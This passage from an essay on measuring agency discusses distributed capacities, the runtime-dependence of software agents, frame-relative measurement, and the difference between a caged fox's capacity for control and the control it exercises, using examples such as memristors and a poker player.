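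The capacities that serve a goal can also lie outside the agent that has the goal. A homeowner who wants a warmer house might hire a surveyor to find where the heat escapes, an architect to work out what would help, and a builder to do it. The homeowner supplies the goal, and the others supply most of the sensing, prediction and precision. Together the four have more control over the temperature of the house than any of them has alone. Similarly, the machinist supplies the goal and the lathe supplies precision, which may be why a better lathe seems to add to the machinist's agency and not to its own.

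Capacities in different places are useful only if they are well connected. In a software agent, the model and the runtime are connected by a stream of text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that the runtime often stores the agent's memory and controls which tools it can use, when it tries again and when it stops. Seemingly trivial changes to the format of the text can alter what the agent does, and a small repair to the runtime can reveal abilities that the model seemed to lack. How much agency a language model has therefore depends partly on its runtime, and can be assessed only if the runtime is specified.

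Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. The observer has to choose the agent's boundary, which variables to treat as possible causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a thermostat changes its output with the temperature but always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so whether it adapts depends on which changes the observer counts.

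*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow. A passenger walking forward through a moving train might move at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and both speeds are objective.

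The comparison with speed is weak in one respect, because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency and leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work. For now, anyone who compares two agents should use the same frame for both and say what it is. They can choose the frame to suit the question. For example, someone deciding whether to give the blind man a new cane should leave the cane out of the agent, while someone planning a crossing for him should include it.

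### A fox in a field and a fox in a cage

A fox in a familiar field can choose where to hunt, where to drink and which hole to bolt down when a dog appears. The same fox in a cage can choose little more than which corner to lie in, although its eyes, brain and legs haven't changed. Its empowerment would also fall. For an agent on an open grid, being confined to nine cells would reduce empowerment over five steps from 5.93 bits to 3.17.

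The solution is to distinguish an agent's capacity for control from the control it exercises at a particular time. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy* uses the example of the best poker player at a table, who loses because of bad luck but would probably have won with different cards. Suppose she has a 55% chance of winning each game against a weaker opponent. If they play nine games in an evening, she will lose more than she wins on 38% of evenings, but over a thousand games she will almost certainly come out ahead. Her results from one evening are therefore poor evidence of how well she plays. Similarly, what a fox does during an hour in a cage is poor evidence of its capacity for control.

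Agents that succeed equally often can also differ in their capacities. The same paper cites simulated agents that perform as well as ordinary reward-seeking ones but behave in much more varied ways. Two foxes might both reach the henhouse every night, one by the only route it has ever used and the other by any of four. An observer who recorded only their success could not tell them apart unless the farmer blocked the first fox's route.

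The paper addresses this problem by examining how a system processes information. It proposes that a system can have agency only if the way it transforms inputs changes with its own past activity. The researchers fed varying signals to three simulated devices. A thermostat-like switch had no memory. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on earlier currents, had memory but followed a fixed rule. Only a modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity met the condition.

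A test of this kind might show that a caged animal can still adapt, but it wouldn't show how much the animal could control outside the cage. The modified memristor passes the test even though it controls very little. To judge how much the animal could control, we need to know how it does in other surroundings, or have good reason to expect that it would do well there.

But new surroundings can also change the capacities themselves. In a strange field, the fox would see as well as before but wouldn't know which holes had a second exit, so its predictions would be worse until it had explored. In fog it couldn't see as far, and on ice its steps would be less precise. A fox that grew up in a cage might never learn to hunt, so opening the door wouldn't give it the control that a wild fox has.

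Even for a single animal, the amount of control depends on which goal we ask about. A cage reduces a fox's control over some things, but if pressing a lever always released food, the caged fox could eat whenever it liked, which a wild fox can't.

### The claim that remains

Sensing, prediction and precision can explain why a change to one system gives it more or less control, but they can't place a lathe, a general, a software agent and a fox on a single scale of agency. The narrowest form of the claim is about a system that already has goals, and assumes that its goals, its independence, its boundary and the range of circumstances it faces stay the same. If the system senses more of what matters to its goals, predicts the effects of its outputs more accurately, or produces outputs closer to the ones it commands, it will usually be able to achieve its goals in more of those circumstances,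 unless a weakness in another capacity, or a lack of something else such as strength, prevents this.
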